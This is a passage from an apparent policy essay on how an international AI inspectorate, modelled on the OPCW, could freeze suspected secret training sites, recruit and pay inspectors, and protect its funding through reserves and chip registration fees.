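How much that limit helps depends on the danger. No embargo would prevent a small group planning a cyberattack from running a model with a trillion weights, because a server with eight of Nvidia's B300 chips has enough fast memory, about 2.3 terabytes, to run one. A government that wanted hundreds of thousands of copies to work on weapons research or on better AI would need far more chips, so losing access to them would hinder it.

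It would be better to act before anyone copies the weights. Inspectors who found strong signs of a hidden run could have the power to freeze the site for 72 hours while the council met. Stopping 100,000 chips costs about $400,000 an hour, so freezing a site that size would cost about $28.8 million.

If every alarm led to a freeze, 24 false alarms a year would cost almost $700 million. A freeze should therefore require evidence from on-site inspectors as well as an alarm. Inspectors could also cut only the outside connections and let the chips keep working. That would cost a training site little, because the chips in a run communicate mainly with one another. A site that serves customers would lose three days of business, so the treaty should provide compensation if the suspicion proved wrong.

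### The OPCW's budget crisis

An inspectorate can also fail for lack of money. Deutsch reported that the OPCW was about €20 million short in November 2026, largely because the United States, its biggest contributor, was in arrears. According to Sputnik, Director-General Sabrina Dallafior ordered every branch of the Secretariat to pause operations from 1 December and review its plans for 2027. Kommersant's *Глава ОЗХО предупредила о риске прекращения операций в организации с 1 января* (2026) gave 1 January as the date operations might stop.

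The pause threatened efforts to destroy newly found munitions in Syria, just when a Syrian government was finally cooperating. *Chemical Security Is National Security* (Koblentz, 2026) had warned in October that the United States had halted funding for finding and destroying chemical weapons. *Washington Reportedly Limits Funding to Key WMD Verification Agencies* (Stricker, 2026) noted that the State Department had described the two agencies concerned as directly advancing American national security.

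The OPCW had little money to spare even before the crisis. For years, members kept their total contributions fixed in cash terms, a policy that the Congressional Research Service's *Organization for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW)* calls zero nominal growth. With 2% inflation, a fixed budget loses 18% of its purchasing power in ten years. According to The Trench's *OPCW*, Dallafior's predecessor, Fernando Arias, told members in 2021 that the OPCW could not keep up its programmes this way, and they allowed a limited adjustment for inflation.

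Members that dislike an investigation need a large majority to cut its funding, as Iran found in 2018. A large contributor can do more damage by withholding its dues, which requires no vote. Under the Convention, a member loses its right to vote only when it owes at least as much as its dues for the previous two full years.

### Hiring and keeping inspectors

For most of its history the OPCW has limited staff to seven years' service. The limit brings in people with recent industrial experience and stops inspectors from depending on the organisation for a whole career, but it also forces out people who know how to run a difficult mission. During the Syrian operations, the OPCW had to rehire inspectors who had served their full term. Members amended the policy in 2023, and in March 2025 the Council allowed rehiring in exceptional cases.

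An AI inspectorate of 200 people with a seven-year limit on service would have to replace about 29 of them every year. Turnover has some advantages in AI, because an engineer who left a laboratory seven years ago may know little about current training methods. But many departing inspectors would probably go to work for companies they had inspected, taking rivals' secrets with them. The treaty would need to include a paid waiting period before inspectors could take such jobs.

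Pay is a bigger obstacle. OPCW inspectors earn roughly $100,000 a year after tax on a UN-style pay scale, while experienced engineers at leading AI companies often earn more than $500,000, including shares. Paying all 200 inspectors $500,000 would cost an inspectorate $100 million a year, which is more than the OPCW's budget but less than the $110 million cost of a single training run at California's threshold.

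Not every inspector needs to be a leading engineer, because counting chips, reading meters and watching gates take training but not experience building frontier models. With 50 engineers at $500,000 and 150 other inspectors at $120,000, the bill falls to $43 million. Companies or governments could also lend staff, but Trapp considers it essential that inspectors take no instructions from any government. An engineer who expects to return to a national agency or an AI company may find that difficult.

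### Protecting the money

The countries that paid the most toward an AI inspectorate would probably also be the ones it inspected most. Under the UN scale, which the OPCW follows with small adjustments, the United States pays 22% and China about 20%. An inspectorate funded on that scale would lose about 42% of its income if both stopped paying.

A reserve equal to one year's budget, paid in by members when they joined, could cover the missing American share for about four and a half years, or both countries' shares for almost two and a half. A lower cap on each country's share would also help, but capping both countries at 10% would raise everyone else's dues by about 38%.

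The inspectorate could instead charge buyers a fee for registering each advanced chip. A $40 fee on five million chips a year would raise $200 million and add only 0.1% to the price of a $40,000 chip. Companies would pay the inspectorate directly, so it would not have to wait for Congress or a finance ministry to release the money. A government could still forbid its companies to pay, but it would have to do so openly, and the treaty could define such an order as a violation.

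Fee income would fall if chip sales did, so the inspectorate would still need a reserve. It should hold the reserve outside the United States and China, because a government that stopped paying might also freeze an account on its territory.
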